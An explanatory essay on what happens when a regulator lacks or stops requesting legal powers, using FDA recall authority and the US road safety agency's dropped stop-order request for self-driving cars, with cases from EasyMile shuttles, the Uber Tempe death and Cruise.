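# What happens when a regulator stops asking for powers it lacks

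## What powers a regulator can lack, and when the lack matters

A regulatory agency is a public body that applies a law to an industry. It writes detailed rules, checks whether firms follow them and acts against those that don't. It can use only the powers a legislature has given it by law, called its statutory authority. Legislatures write those laws with existing products in mind, so a new technology can leave an agency responsible for a hazard it has no legal means to stop. The agency may then ask for more power. Sometimes it later stops asking because its leaders, or the government above them, have changed their minds.

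American cosmetics law offers a small example of such a gap. In March 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had found asbestos in three make-up products from Claire's, a chain of accessory shops with many young customers. Claire's refused FDA's request to recall them. Two senior officials said in a statement, reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the agency "does not have authority to mandate a recall". Short of going to court, FDA could only warn people not to use the products. In the same statement it called for wider powers over cosmetics, according to WGBH's *FDA Says It Found Asbestos in Makeup at Claire's* (2019); the law on its role dated from 1938. Congress has since given FDA the power to order such recalls, and the agency's *Cosmetics News & Events* page lists draft guidance on them from December 2025.

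### The powers and when they act

Most arguments about a safety regulator's reach concern seven powers, which act at different points in a product's life.

| Power | What it lets the agency do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | Keep a product off the market until the government has approved it | Before sale or release |
| Testing power | Require a firm to hand over a product for government tests | Before or after release |
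| Information demand | Require a firm to report data or answer questions | At any time |
| Audit power | Inspect a firm's records, systems and staff without its consent | At any time |
| Stop order | Halt a product or practice at once, before anyone has formally proved a defect | When a serious hazard comes to light |
| Recall power | Make a firm fix or withdraw a product already in use | After release, usually once the agency has established a defect |
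| Civil penalty | Fine a firm without a criminal conviction | After a violation |

Where the law doesn't require approval before sale, it usually relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the agency checks afterwards. An agency that can't compel a firm to do something may also seek a voluntary agreement, which the firm is free to decline or leave.

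Information demands, audits and tests stop nothing by themselves, but an agency without them may never learn that it has something to recall. How much each one matters depends on the product. FDA needed no special power to get samples of Claire's make-up for testing, because the make-up was on open shelves. A regulator can't get samples this way when a company keeps its product on its own premises.

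An agency can have strong powers at one stage of a product's life and weak ones at the next, as American law on food chemicals shows. A new food additive generally needs FDA's authorisation before anyone may sell it, with exceptions such as substances "generally recognized as safe". Once a chemical is on the market, FDA has much less authority to make firms supply updated safety information. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the agency asks Congress for power to require that information and to make firms reassess the chemicals they use.

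The same request contains a proposal on infant formula and other foods that combines several linked powers. Formula makers would have to report every positive product test for a relevant pathogen. They would also have to test the riskiest surfaces in their factories for pathogens and keep the results for FDA to inspect, on site or remotely. For foods generally, FDA could set binding limits on contaminants, and firms would test their finished products. The proposal also covers mandatory recall of food above the limits. Without the reporting and monitoring duties, FDA would still have the recall power, but it would have to find the contamination some other way before using it.

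A stop order and a recall differ mostly in timing. A recall generally follows an investigation, which the firm can contest, whereas a stop order takes effect while the investigation is still open. This difference may matter little for a hazard that builds up over years, but one that spreads within hours may do its damage before a recall begins.

### How a US agency asks for power

An American agency usually needs White House clearance before it can ask Congress for new powers. The White House has screened agencies' legislative proposals since the 1930s, a process called "central clearance" (Rudalevige (2020)). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also assembles the president's budget, does the screening. Its rules are in Circular A-19, which OMB (1979) issued in its present form. OMB's director restated the main points for all agencies in March 2025 (Vought (2025), in *Legislative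 Coordination and Clearance*).

Each year, along with its budget request, an agency sends OMB a programme of the laws it wants to propose in the next session of Congress. It attaches a separate list of ideas it is still considering and says when it expects to decide on them. The agency then sends OMB each draft bill, with a justification and an estimate of the money and staff it would need. OMB circulates the draft to other interested agencies, which may accept it, suggest amendments or offer a substitute. Staff on all sides try to settle the differences. If the bill still conflicts with the administration's objectives, OMB withholds clearance and the agency is not allowed to send it to Congress.

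OMB also reviews agencies' testimony and letters about bills already before Congress. Under the 1979 circular, an agency that disagreed with OMB's advice on a pending bill could keep its own view if it reported the advice in full. Vought describes a stricter practice, in which OMB makes sure that testimony and letters fit administration policy before they go to Congress. A few agencies are exempt from all this review because a statute requires them to send their proposals directly to Congress.

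The circular also covers more than draft bills. It defines proposed legislation to include any written proposal for a federal law that an agency plans to make public, such as a passage in an annual or special report. An agency therefore needs clearance even to suggest in print powers it might like.

One large exception is that an agency may help draft a bill without clearance when a member of Congress asks, if it states that the help commits neither itself nor the administration to a position. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, finds that agencies give such technical help more often than they draft their own statutes (ACUS). In practice, it can be hard to separate technical help from taking a position. The Regulatory Review's *When Politicians Are Not Experts, Agencies Step In* reports that most agency staff interviewed by the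 legal scholar Christopher Walker believed that congressional aides asking for drafting help actually wanted to know where the agency stood. An agency can therefore press for a power in private without any public record of the request, and it can also want a power that OMB will not let it request.

It therefore helps to be exact about what an agency did. An agency makes a formal request when its proposal for a particular power passes clearance and goes to Congress in a draft bill, a budget document or testimony. It floats an option when it describes a power that Congress might grant without asking for it, as the US road safety agency did in its 2016 policy on self-driving cars. It withdraws a request when it announces that it no longer wants the power. An agency may also never make a request, either because its leaders see no need or because OMB has refused, and outsiders can't tell which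 reason applies.

Many requests end without any announcement. According to the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, FDA can order a drug recall only for controlled substances (drugs, such as opioids, that the law restricts because people may abuse them), and only in certain circumstances. For fiscal 2025, FDA proposed extending this power to all human and animal drugs, as it had in an earlier list of proposals. *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) gives the titles of all 27 items on the fiscal 2027 list, and none mentions a general drug recall power. The closest proposal would let FDA pull a product from the market if its maker had not reported where the active ingredient came from.

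The presidency changed in January 2025, between the two budgets. We can't tell from the lists whether FDA's staff stopped wanting the broader power or the White House stopped clearing the request. Either way, it counts as a dropped request, meaning one that the agency, or the government it belongs to, withdraws or stops repeating. Congress can still act on its own. A House bill from March 2026 would extend the recall power to all drugs. The bill had gone to committee when the bill tracker used for PolicySoup's *H.R. 7980 (119th) Legislative Design* described it.

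### When a missing power constrains a regulator

Agencies lack a great many powers, and most of the gaps never matter. A missing power constrained a regulator if five things were all true:

1. The regulator wanted to act.
2. Its existing powers could not do the job in time.
3. The missing power could have done it in time.
4. The regulator would have used that power.
5. Nobody else closed the gap, whether the firm itself, a court or another public body.

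Each condition rules out a common mistake. If an agency's leaders saw no hazard, its statute did not hold it back. If the agency could have reached the same end by means it already had, and chose not to, it lacked will or staff. Having a power also doesn't guarantee that an agency will use it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, a study of how British regulators enforce environmental and farming rules, say officials may hold back because they lack money or political support, fear a backlash from business, or doubt that their evidence would stand up.

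The Claire's case meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. FDA wanted a recall, an order would have produced one, and since FDA had already asked for a recall, it would very probably have ordered one if it could. It is less clear how much the missing power mattered, because the company acted without an order. Claire's rejected the findings but said it had already removed the three products from its stores (AP's *FDA warns of asbestos in Claire's makeup, company disputes* (2019)). A week after the warning, it announced a voluntary recall, though it still disputed the tests (ABC News' *Claire's issues voluntary recall of 3 makeup products* (2019)). The missing power therefore delayed the recall by about a week, and during that week the danger came mainly from make-up that customers already had at home.

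A much longer delay came before FDA's warning. A year earlier, in March 2018, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had published results showing asbestos in the same three products, WGBH reported. A recall power would have shortened that year only if FDA had been ready to order a recall sooner. Requiring makers to test and report, or to get approval before sale, would have addressed the delay more directly. Officials may therefore complain of lacking one power when the lack of another caused more delay.

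### Lacking the power and ceasing to ask for it

Even if all five conditions hold and the agency had once asked for the power, dropping the request may not have caused the harm, because the legislature might have refused anyway. Whether the lack mattered depends on what the agency would have done with the power, but the effect of ceasing to ask also depends on what the legislature would have done.

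A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let *a* be the chance that the legislature grants the power if the agency keeps asking, and *b* the chance that it does so if the agency stops. Let *u* be the chance that the agency, once it holds the power, uses it in time to avert a given failure. Having the power for certain would avert a share *u* of the failures. Continuing to ask averts only

(*a* − *b*) × *u*.

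In an invented example, asking raises the chance of a grant from 10% to 30%, and the agency would use the power in time in half of all cases. Continuing to ask then prevents 0.20 × 0.5, or 10%, of the failures on average. If 40 failures would occur without the power, holding it would prevent 20 of them on average, and continuing to ask would prevent 4. Lacking the power is therefore a serious problem in this example, while dropping the request does fairly little harm. If the legislature will not change its mind, asking does not affect the chance of a grant (*a* equals *b*), so dropping the request causes no extra failures, however badly the agency needs the power.

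Estimating *a* − *b* is hard because nobody observes the same legislature both with and without a request. The recall bill for drugs shows that *b* need not be zero. FDA did gain its cosmetics powers after calling for them in public, but we can't tell from the sequence alone whether the call made the difference. Timing also matters. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026) notes that Congress is free to ignore a president's budget, but argues that the fiscal 2027 proposals may count for more than usual. Congress must soon renew the programmes under which makers of medical products pay fees to FDA, and a proposal that is ready by then could be included in the renewal bill. Asking also carries a risk, since a firm may later cite the request in court as an admission that the agency lacks the power.

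The formula also treats *u* as fixed, which makes the case for asking look stronger than it is. An agency often drops a request because its new leaders dislike the power. Those leaders would be slow to use it even if the legislature granted it, so *u* falls when the agency drops the request. Any harm from not asking comes later, when other leaders want to use the power but the years in which the legislature might have been persuaded to grant it have passed.

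### How an unused sanction can still work

Counting only the times an agency would have used a power can understate the power's value. The best-known argument for this is in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Regulators and scholars had long disagreed over whether firms obey only when they fear punishment or respond better to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides were partly right. Persuasion is cheap and preserves goodwill, but some firms will exploit it. Punishment deters those firms, but it is expensive and insults managers who meant to comply.

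Their answer borrows the tit-for-tat strategy from game theory. The regulator starts by cooperating, turns tough if the firm cheats and forgives the firm once it returns to compliance. This requires increasingly severe sanctions, which they draw as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator can do most of its work at the base because the upper levels exist. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, that signalling the capacity to escalate motivates firms to solve problems cooperatively lower down.

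In a hypothetical case, a recall would cost a firm $1 million, and refusing a polite request for one would cost it $300,000 in lost reputation. If the agency cannot order a recall, the firm saves $700,000 by refusing. If the agency can order one and back the order with a $500,000 fine, refusing has an expected cost of $300,000 plus *p* times $1.5 million, where *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that a refusal will bring an order. Once *p* passes roughly 47%, refusing costs more than the recall, and a firm that cares only about money agrees at the first request. The agency never issues the order, so anyone who looked only at its enforcement record would conclude that it didn't need the power.

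Ayres and Braithwaite could point to a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which Braithwaite and colleagues had found a group that held enormous powers and almost never used them. They called these agencies "benign big guns". The central bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank, but preferred to talk to it privately. The researchers could not measure how well these agencies met their goals, so the study shows that strong powers and gentle persuasion go together, but not whether the combination works.

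*Escalation of Scrutiny*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, models how industrial plants respond to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which fines repeat offenders heavily and places them in a special category of high-priority violators. In the model, removing this escalation would increase the damage from pollution. This supports the ladder of sanctions as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that a sanction can work without ever being used, because the agency does impose these penalties on some plants.

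The main objection is that an unused threat works only if firms believe in it, and they often have good reason not to. Baldwin and Black point out that legislators may have given the regulator no severe sanction, or one too severe ever to use, such as revoking the licence of a major utility. In the example above, a recall power that the firm expects the agency to use one time in ten changes nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this danger, which is why they wanted many graded sanctions instead of one drastic one. But the legislature has to create those sanctions, and escalating through them takes money and political backing. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, concludes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Baldwin and Black add that competition or the habits of an industry may influence a firm's conduct far more than its regulator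 does.

Reserve powers can still be worth having despite this objection, but a claim that they deter firms needs evidence that firms expected the agency to act. Publicity can create some of the same pressure, and it seems to have prompted Claire's to act within a week. Two more cosmetic products, one of them from Claire's, tested positive that spring, and their sellers had recalled them by the time FDA (2019) issued its alert in June.

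Escalation also takes time. Baldwin and Black argue that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, moving up one step at a time may not be feasible, and the right response may be to go straight to the higher levels. A regulator facing such a risk needs a strong sanction it can use immediately, because one available only after a long procedure would help little.

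## Self-driving cars: the powers the US road safety agency sought and then dropped

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles and investigates defects in vehicles already on the road. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, labeling each one as meeting the standards. NHTSA later buys some new models from dealers and tests them. It can't test every model against every standard each year, so it concentrates on the failures most likely to hurt people.

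NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle fails a safety standard or has a dangerous defect that no standard covers, but it seldom needs to. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a March 2017 briefing for Congress, counts 1,039 recalls in 2016. Makers began 947 of them based on their own findings, and the other 92 were influenced by NHTSA findings. Makers probably recall vehicles without being ordered to partly because they could be fined. In a 2016 Federal Register rule on civil penalties, NHTSA warned that a maker who resists a recall request risks a penalty even if it disagrees in good faith that a defect exists.

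The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) explains that, under self-certification, no specific federal rule stopped a maker from selling a car with a self-driving system if the car had a conventional design and met the existing standards. Very few of those standards covered how such a system drives, so a maker could certify the brakes and seat belts without certifying anything about the driving software. NHTSA could still act if the software proved defective, but only after the car was on the road.

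### The request to Congress in 2014 and 2015

The department first asked for more power over all vehicles, including self-driving ones. In 2014 it sent Congress a large transport funding bill, the GROW AMERICA Act, with a chapter on vehicle safety. The chapter's most relevant proposals were a much higher limit on fines and a form of stop order.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *GROW AMERICA Act* would have raised the cap on civil penalties for a related series of violations from $35 million to $300 million. Soon after the bill went to Congress, General Motors agreed to pay the existing maximum over faulty ignition switches, which could slip out of position and keep airbags from inflating in a crash. The company acknowledged 15 deaths and recalled 2.2 million vehicles, so the fine came to about $16 a vehicle. The proposed maximum would have come to about $136. Under the existing cap,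 NHTSA imposed over $126 million in fines in 2014, more than it had collected in its previous 43 years, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

The stop order was meant to reduce the delay caused by existing law, which required NHTSA to establish a defect and hear from the manufacturer before it could make the company halt sales or repair vehicles. Under the 2014 text, the Secretary of Transportation could declare an imminent hazard after an initial decision that a defect or a breach of a standard presented "an immediate likelihood of death or serious injury". The department would notify the manufacturer at once, publish the decision and allow up to ten days for a reply. It would then make a final decision and could order the manufacturer to act.

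A second version of the bill followed in March 2015, and the department described the power in stronger terms. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Summary of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Provisions*, which seems to describe this second bill, says NHTSA could issue orders without first finding a defect or hearing from the manufacturer. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA's Enforcement Priorities Made Clear in U.S. DOT's Transportation Bill* (2015) describes the power more cautiously, as an order to stop sales or make repairs once the agency determined that a defect posed an imminent hazard, and quotes the department's assurance that the threshold would be high. Under either description, the order would have come much sooner than a contested recall.

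Both bills also addressed software, and would have required NHTSA to write rules or guidelines on how makers design, test and validate safety-related electronics. Foley & Lardner pointed out that none of NHTSA's existing standards worked this way. They set out how a finished vehicle must perform, whereas the new rules or guidelines would have governed how engineers built it.

In October 2015, NHTSA's head asked a House subcommittee for the higher penalties and for imminent-hazard authority like that of other safety regulators (Rosekind, 2015, *Statement of National Highway Traffic Safety Administrator Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D*). He called the failure to close gaps in the agency's powers, staff and money "a known risk to safety". The request was formal, since it was made through a draft bill and testimony to Congress.

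The GROW AMERICA bill stalled in committee, but Congress granted part of the request in its own transport law, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, passed in December 2015. The act tripled the cap on fines to $105 million and raised the maximum for each violation from $7,000 to $21,000. These increases took effect only after NHTSA issued a rule explaining how it would set penalties, which it did within three months. The department had asked for $25,000 per violation, so it got most of the increase it wanted there, but only about a quarter of the increase it wanted in the cap. The cap matters more in a large case, since a maker reaches it after 5,000 violations at the maximum rate.

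The FAST Act did not include the stop order. Nine months later, the department wrote that NHTSA would still need a statutory amendment to issue one. House Democrats had separately proposed a vehicle safety bill in September 2014 that also had a section on imminent hazards, but LegiScan's *US HB5654* (2014) records that it died in committee.

The reason Congress left the power out is less clear. Senator John Thune, who chaired the committee responsible, explained why he resisted giving NHTSA much more money. The department's inspector general had found serious weaknesses in how the agency trained its staff and chose what to investigate, and Thune wanted those fixed first. His argument partly applies to new powers too, because an agency can't order anyone to stop a hazard it has missed. But Thune was talking about funding, so his remarks don't establish why Congress left out the stop order.

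### The five authorities in the 2016 policy

In September 2016, the department published its first full policy on highly automated vehicles, meaning those whose systems watch the road instead of relying on a human driver to do it. Most of the policy was guidance for makers and states. The last section listed new "authorities" that might help NHTSA keep up with the technology and noted whether each would require a new law.

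| Authority | What it would let NHTSA do | New statute needed, by the department's account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance | Require test results, data and risk analyses from makers before deployment | Not for many of the tools |
| Pre-market approval | Keep a self-driving vehicle off the market until NHTSA had approved it | Yes |
| Cease-and-desist authority | Order immediate action against an imminent hazard | Yes |
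| Wider exemptions | Excuse more vehicles from existing standards, and for longer | Yes |
| Control of software changes after sale | Regulate updates to vehicles already in use | No, though NHTSA might need new rules |

The wider exemptions on the list would have loosened regulation for companies whose designs broke existing standards, for instance by having no steering wheel. The law let NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years if they were as safe as ordinary ones. Some makers had told the agency that this was too few to yield useful data. The department suggested 5,000 a year for up to five years, or 25,000 in all, perhaps on condition that makers shared their data.

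NHTSA also already had some power over software. A software update counts as new vehicle equipment, so the maker must certify that it meets any standard that applies. If an update creates an unreasonable risk, NHTSA can use its ordinary recall power. The agency could also demand reports on crashes involving test vehicles and require better data recorders without new powers from Congress.

NHTSA also had a separate list of smaller tools, which included varying the course used in safety tests. If a dummy pedestrian always steps out at the same point on a test track, a maker could program the car to brake there whether or not its sensors had detected anything. The law requires safety standards to be "objective", which in the 1970s came to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions. NHTSA believed that the law already allowed it to vary the course, but thought an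 amendment would remove any doubt.

The department took no position on whether NHTSA should have these powers, writing that it "does not intend to advocate or oppose any of the tools", and it asked the public for comments. In the terms used earlier, it floated options. Its neutrality on the stop order is a little odd, because the same department, also under Secretary Anthony Foxx, had asked Congress for that power the year before. The disclaimer covered every item and may only have been a way to invite comment, so it doesn't prove that anyone had changed their mind. Still, the department had weakened its public case for the stop order before the presidency changed hands.

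### The argument over approving cars before sale

Pre-market approval was the most radical idea on the list. The U.S. Department of Transportation said it would require at least two new legal provisions. One would ban the manufacture and sale of a highly automated vehicle until NHTSA had assessed and approved it. The other would set up the assessment process, in which NHTSA would test prototypes against existing standards and judge the features that no standard covered.

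The department thought official approval might make the public more willing to trust the cars, and might even speed up their introduction. Such approval had a precedent in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves complex software such as autopilots before airlines can use it.

But the FAA told NHTSA that the comparison had limits. The FAA deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, while many carmakers bring out new models every year. A slow approval could hold up a whole model year. NHTSA would also need many more experts. In 2015 its budget for investigating defects was $10.6 million, 23% less than ten years earlier after adjusting for inflation, and approving vehicles would have been a much larger job than investigating defects.

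The hardest problem with an approval system was the lack of standards to test against. Until NHTSA wrote standards for automated driving, its staff would have to rely on engineering judgement, and makers would struggle to predict what would pass. The lack of standards also weakens self-certification, since makers have little to certify, so both sides of the argument can cite it. Approval would cause delay and uncertainty, but it would at least leave the judgement to someone other than the seller.

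The department outlined a compromise in which manufacturers would keep certifying the features that existing standards covered, while NHTSA or an outside expert approved the rest. As the agency wrote new standards, features would move from approval to self-certification. The department's hazardous materials office already ran a similar mixed system, leaving most shipments to self-certification but requiring explosives to be approved by both an independent body and the office itself. The compromise would have made the approval work more manageable, but NHTSA would still have needed a new statute and people able to judge unfamiliar software.

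The department also gave a good account of the case for keeping the existing approach. It wrote that self-certification combined with selective testing "historically has worked well" and that serious breaches of the standards were rare. That record is evidence for the approach, but it comes from cars with human drivers and from features that NHTSA knew how to measure. It is weaker evidence for a driving system whose main risk lies outside the standards.

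### How the list disappeared

The Trump administration replaced the policy in September 2017, a year after its publication. The replacement, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, offered what NHTSA called a "nonregulatory approach", with voluntary guidance for companies and advice for states. It dropped the section on new powers and another explaining the powers NHTSA already had.

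The new secretary, Elaine Chao, wrote that the department should encourage the technology rather than hamper it. The document adds that the government did not want to create unnecessary barriers to progress. These are reasons for a lighter approach in general. The law firm K&L Gates, which considered the removal the most significant change, noted that NHTSA, in its guidance to manufacturers, promised information about its current powers on its website and did not mention new ones.

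NHTSA addressed its powers in one place, in reply to several states that had asked what it could do about self-driving cars. It said it had "broad enforcement authority" over new technologies, including this one. A year earlier, in 2016, the department had warned that existing tools might not be enough. No relevant law had changed in between. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because NHTSA could pursue defects in any car, and the 2016 warning was about what it could do before a defect came to light or in the first days afterwards.

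The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the carmakers' trade group, welcomed the new guidance. It said the guidance struck "the right balance", letting innovations thrive while the government "keeps a watchful eye", according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Vehicle Makers Get to Steer Own Safety Oversight* (2017). Industry groups also wanted the federal government to take a stronger lead so that they would not face different rules in each state.

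*NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the section on new powers the most controversial part of the old policy and praised the department for preventing overregulation. It also objected that the 2016 policy had asked companies for a supposedly voluntary safety assessment covering 15 topics, but had urged states to require it before they issued testing permits. California then proposed to do so, which would have given the federal guidance nearly the force of law for companies that wanted to test there.

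The institute's complaint is fair as a criticism of unclear guidance, but it is a weaker argument against the powers themselves, because Congress could have specified in a statute exactly what companies had to do. The stop order, in particular, would have placed no burden on a company until its vehicles presented an immediate danger.

Consumer groups had wanted more even from the 2016 policy. Consumers Union (2016), the advocacy arm of the magazine Consumer Reports, asked for "diligent oversight at every step", with NHTSA collecting and publishing data and then setting strong standards. Its policy analyst told Congress the next summer that the effect of self-driving cars on safety was not yet clear (Wallace, 2017, *Statement of William C. Wallace, Policy Analyst, Consumers Union*). After the new guidance came out, the group argued that companies and policymakers should expect self-driving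 cars to be significantly safer than ordinary ones, rather than settle for cars that are only as safe or slightly safer (*CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems*).

The objection applies to self-certification itself, because without a standard the maker decides how safe is safe enough. The Center for Auto Safety's *Tell the Department of Transportation what you think about its hands-off approach* (2017) said more bluntly that the guidance gave makers ultimate control over Americans' safety. But much of what Consumers Union asked for did not depend on the missing powers, since NHTSA could already write standards and demand many kinds of data. For those requests, it lacked the will to act, or the research and staff to do so.

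### What the agency dropped

The stop order is the only one of these powers that the department plainly requested and then dropped. The department asked Congress for it in two bills and in testimony, later listed it as an option, and then removed it from its policy without announcing a withdrawal. Congress had already granted much of the higher penalty cap before the 2016 policy appeared. That policy treated pre-market approval and wider exemptions as ideas under study and endorsed neither, so in 2017 the department abandoned a public discussion of them rather than a request.

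NHTSA also gave up some measures that did not need Congress's permission. In 2016, its *Fact Sheet* on the new tools had included making the 15-point safety assessment compulsory. The 2017 guidance only invited companies to publish a self-assessment, and they no longer had to send the agency anything to follow it. NHTSA kept its legal power to demand reports, which a later administrator could use without asking Congress. The power to issue stop orders, however, would require a new law.

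Another request for the power to issue stop orders might well have failed. Congress had not granted it in 2015, when the department was openly asking and the General Motors deaths were recent. But few self-driving cars were on the road then, and lawmakers had little reason to think about a fault that could be present in every vehicle of a fleet at once. The crashes and recalls that came later might have changed their minds.

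## Self-driving cars: what the agency could and could not do afterwards

In March 2018, six months after the department dropped its list of possible new powers, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Since then NHTSA has dealt with shuttles, robotaxis (driverless taxis) and driver-assistance systems that malfunctioned or that drivers misused. It stopped some within days and took more than two years to get others changed. Its speed depended largely on whether the company needed a government permit, and that requirement often had little to do with how dangerous the vehicle was.

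### Shuttles that needed permission

NHTSA's quickest action concerned the EZ10, a small driverless shuttle built by the French company EasyMile. The shuttle didn't meet American safety standards, so nobody could import one without NHTSA's permission. In March 2018 the agency let Transdev North America, a transport operator, import one temporarily for a demonstration project. Transdev then used it to carry schoolchildren in Babcock Ranch, a community in southwest Florida.

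In October 2018 NHTSA told Transdev to stop at once because it had neither disclosed this use nor obtained approval for it. The agency threatened to fine Transdev, cancel its import permission or force it to export the vehicle, and Transdev agreed to stop. NHTSA only had to show that Transdev had gone beyond the terms of its permission, not that the shuttle was defective or had hurt anyone.

The second halt came after an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, injured a passenger on February 20, 2020. The shuttle was travelling at about seven miles an hour when it braked hard for no obvious reason and threw her from her seat. Five days later NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020). EasyMile said the shuttle had made an emergency stop, as it was programmed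 to do.

NHTSA had not yet established what went wrong. Duncan (2020) wrote in *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* that the agency had "all but" ordered the shuttles off the road by telling operators in a letter that carrying passengers might pose an unacceptable risk. In May it let EasyMile resume service after the company proposed six corrective actions (Fox Business, *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*). It also said it would review plans from the importers, who held a separate permit for each shuttle. A stop order would have worked in much the same way.

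Comparing the shuttles with other self-driving vehicles resembles an experiment, though nobody planned it, because the same agency oversaw both at the same time under the same administration. The agency could quickly stop the shuttles because they needed its permission. They needed it because they were imported and did not meet existing design standards, not because Congress thought them especially dangerous. A company that put self-driving software in an ordinary car that met the standards needed no such permission, even if the car travelled ten times as fast.

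Until April 2025, NHTSA's demonstration exemptions covered only imported vehicles. NHTSA issued the first one for American-built vehicles to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox had earlier self-certified that its vehicle, which has no traditional driving controls, met the federal standards. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2022 and closed the investigation in 2025 when it granted the exemption, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met every standard (Just Auto). It took about three years to settle whether Zoox needed permission, whereas nobody disputed that the shuttles did.

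The comparison is imperfect because the agency might have been slower to act against Tesla even with the same legal power. Halting 16 slow shuttles inconvenienced few people, and EasyMile had far less political weight than a large American carmaker. Jason Levine, who then ran the Center for Auto Safety, told Duncan that the halt might have been right but that its timing "smacks of a PR stunt". The halt came on the day that federal accident investigators held a hearing on a Tesla crash and criticised NHTSA's oversight of the company.

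Still, the shuttle cases suggest that NHTSA would have used a stop order, because the administration that had dropped the request was willing to halt self-driving vehicles on thin evidence when the law made it easy.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A safety operator had been in charge of it for about 19 minutes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board (NTSB) is an independent federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them.

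The board found that the immediate cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and that Uber's lax safety programme had contributed (Claims Journal (2019)). It also blamed the state's transport department for what NTSB investigators called "insufficient oversight" of testing.

A stop order would have added little after the crash, because Uber suspended all its self-driving tests and Arizona's governor barred the company from testing there eight days later. Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December, with revised software and new restrictions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

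A stop order would probably not have prevented the death either, because NHTSA would have had to know about the hazard first. A compulsory safety report might have revealed it. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require one from every company testing self-driving systems on public roads and check whether each company's safeguards were adequate. Those safeguards were to include monitoring whether the operator was paying attention, which was the failure at Tempe.

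In March 2020, NHTSA declined to require the reports, saying that this would not be "appropriate at this time" (NHTSA, 2020). It said that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the fastest way to achieve transparency and safety. It did not claim in its reply that it lacked the legal power to require the reports. In 2016, the department had thought that NHTSA could impose many such requirements under existing law.

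Only 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California had submitted a voluntary safety self-assessment, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some were detailed and technical while others were "marketing brochures". NHTSA did not evaluate or approve any of the assessments.

The agency defended its caution more fully that December, in a notice asking for comments on a future safety framework. NHTSA (2020) warned that a standard written too early might measure the wrong thing and give people false confidence. It expected most self-driving vehicles to stay in testing for several years, and planned to use its defect powers against any unreasonable risks as small deployments began.

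This is a reasonable argument against setting a pass mark for driving software in 2020, but a weak one against asking how a company keeps its safety operators awake and off their phones, because judging that doesn't require an agreed measure of driving skill. The NTSB's reply to the notice still listed its unfulfilled recommendations (NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021)). NHTSA therefore could have acted on safety reports but was unwilling to.

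### Crash reports under an existing power

In June 2021, after a new president took office, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. Without any new law from Congress, the agency relied on its long-standing power to demand information from manufacturers, which it had chosen not to use for safety reports 15 months earlier.

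The order let the agency spot problems without waiting for complaints or news reports. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after reviewing video and the reports that the company had submitted under the order, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. Avride's self-driving cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to other vehicles and stationary objects. The current administration made the order less burdensome from June 2025 (Congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*) but kept the basic duty to report.

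This is the best evidence that NHTSA could have done much more after 2017 with the powers it already had. Crash reports don't keep a vehicle off the road, though, and they depend on companies to describe their own crashes honestly.

### Cruise and the California suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other cities. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

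| Date | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2023 | NHTSA opens a defect investigation into how Cruise cars behave around pedestrians | 2 weeks |
| October 24, 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars | 22 days |
| October 26, 2023 | Cruise halts driverless service in every state | 24 days |
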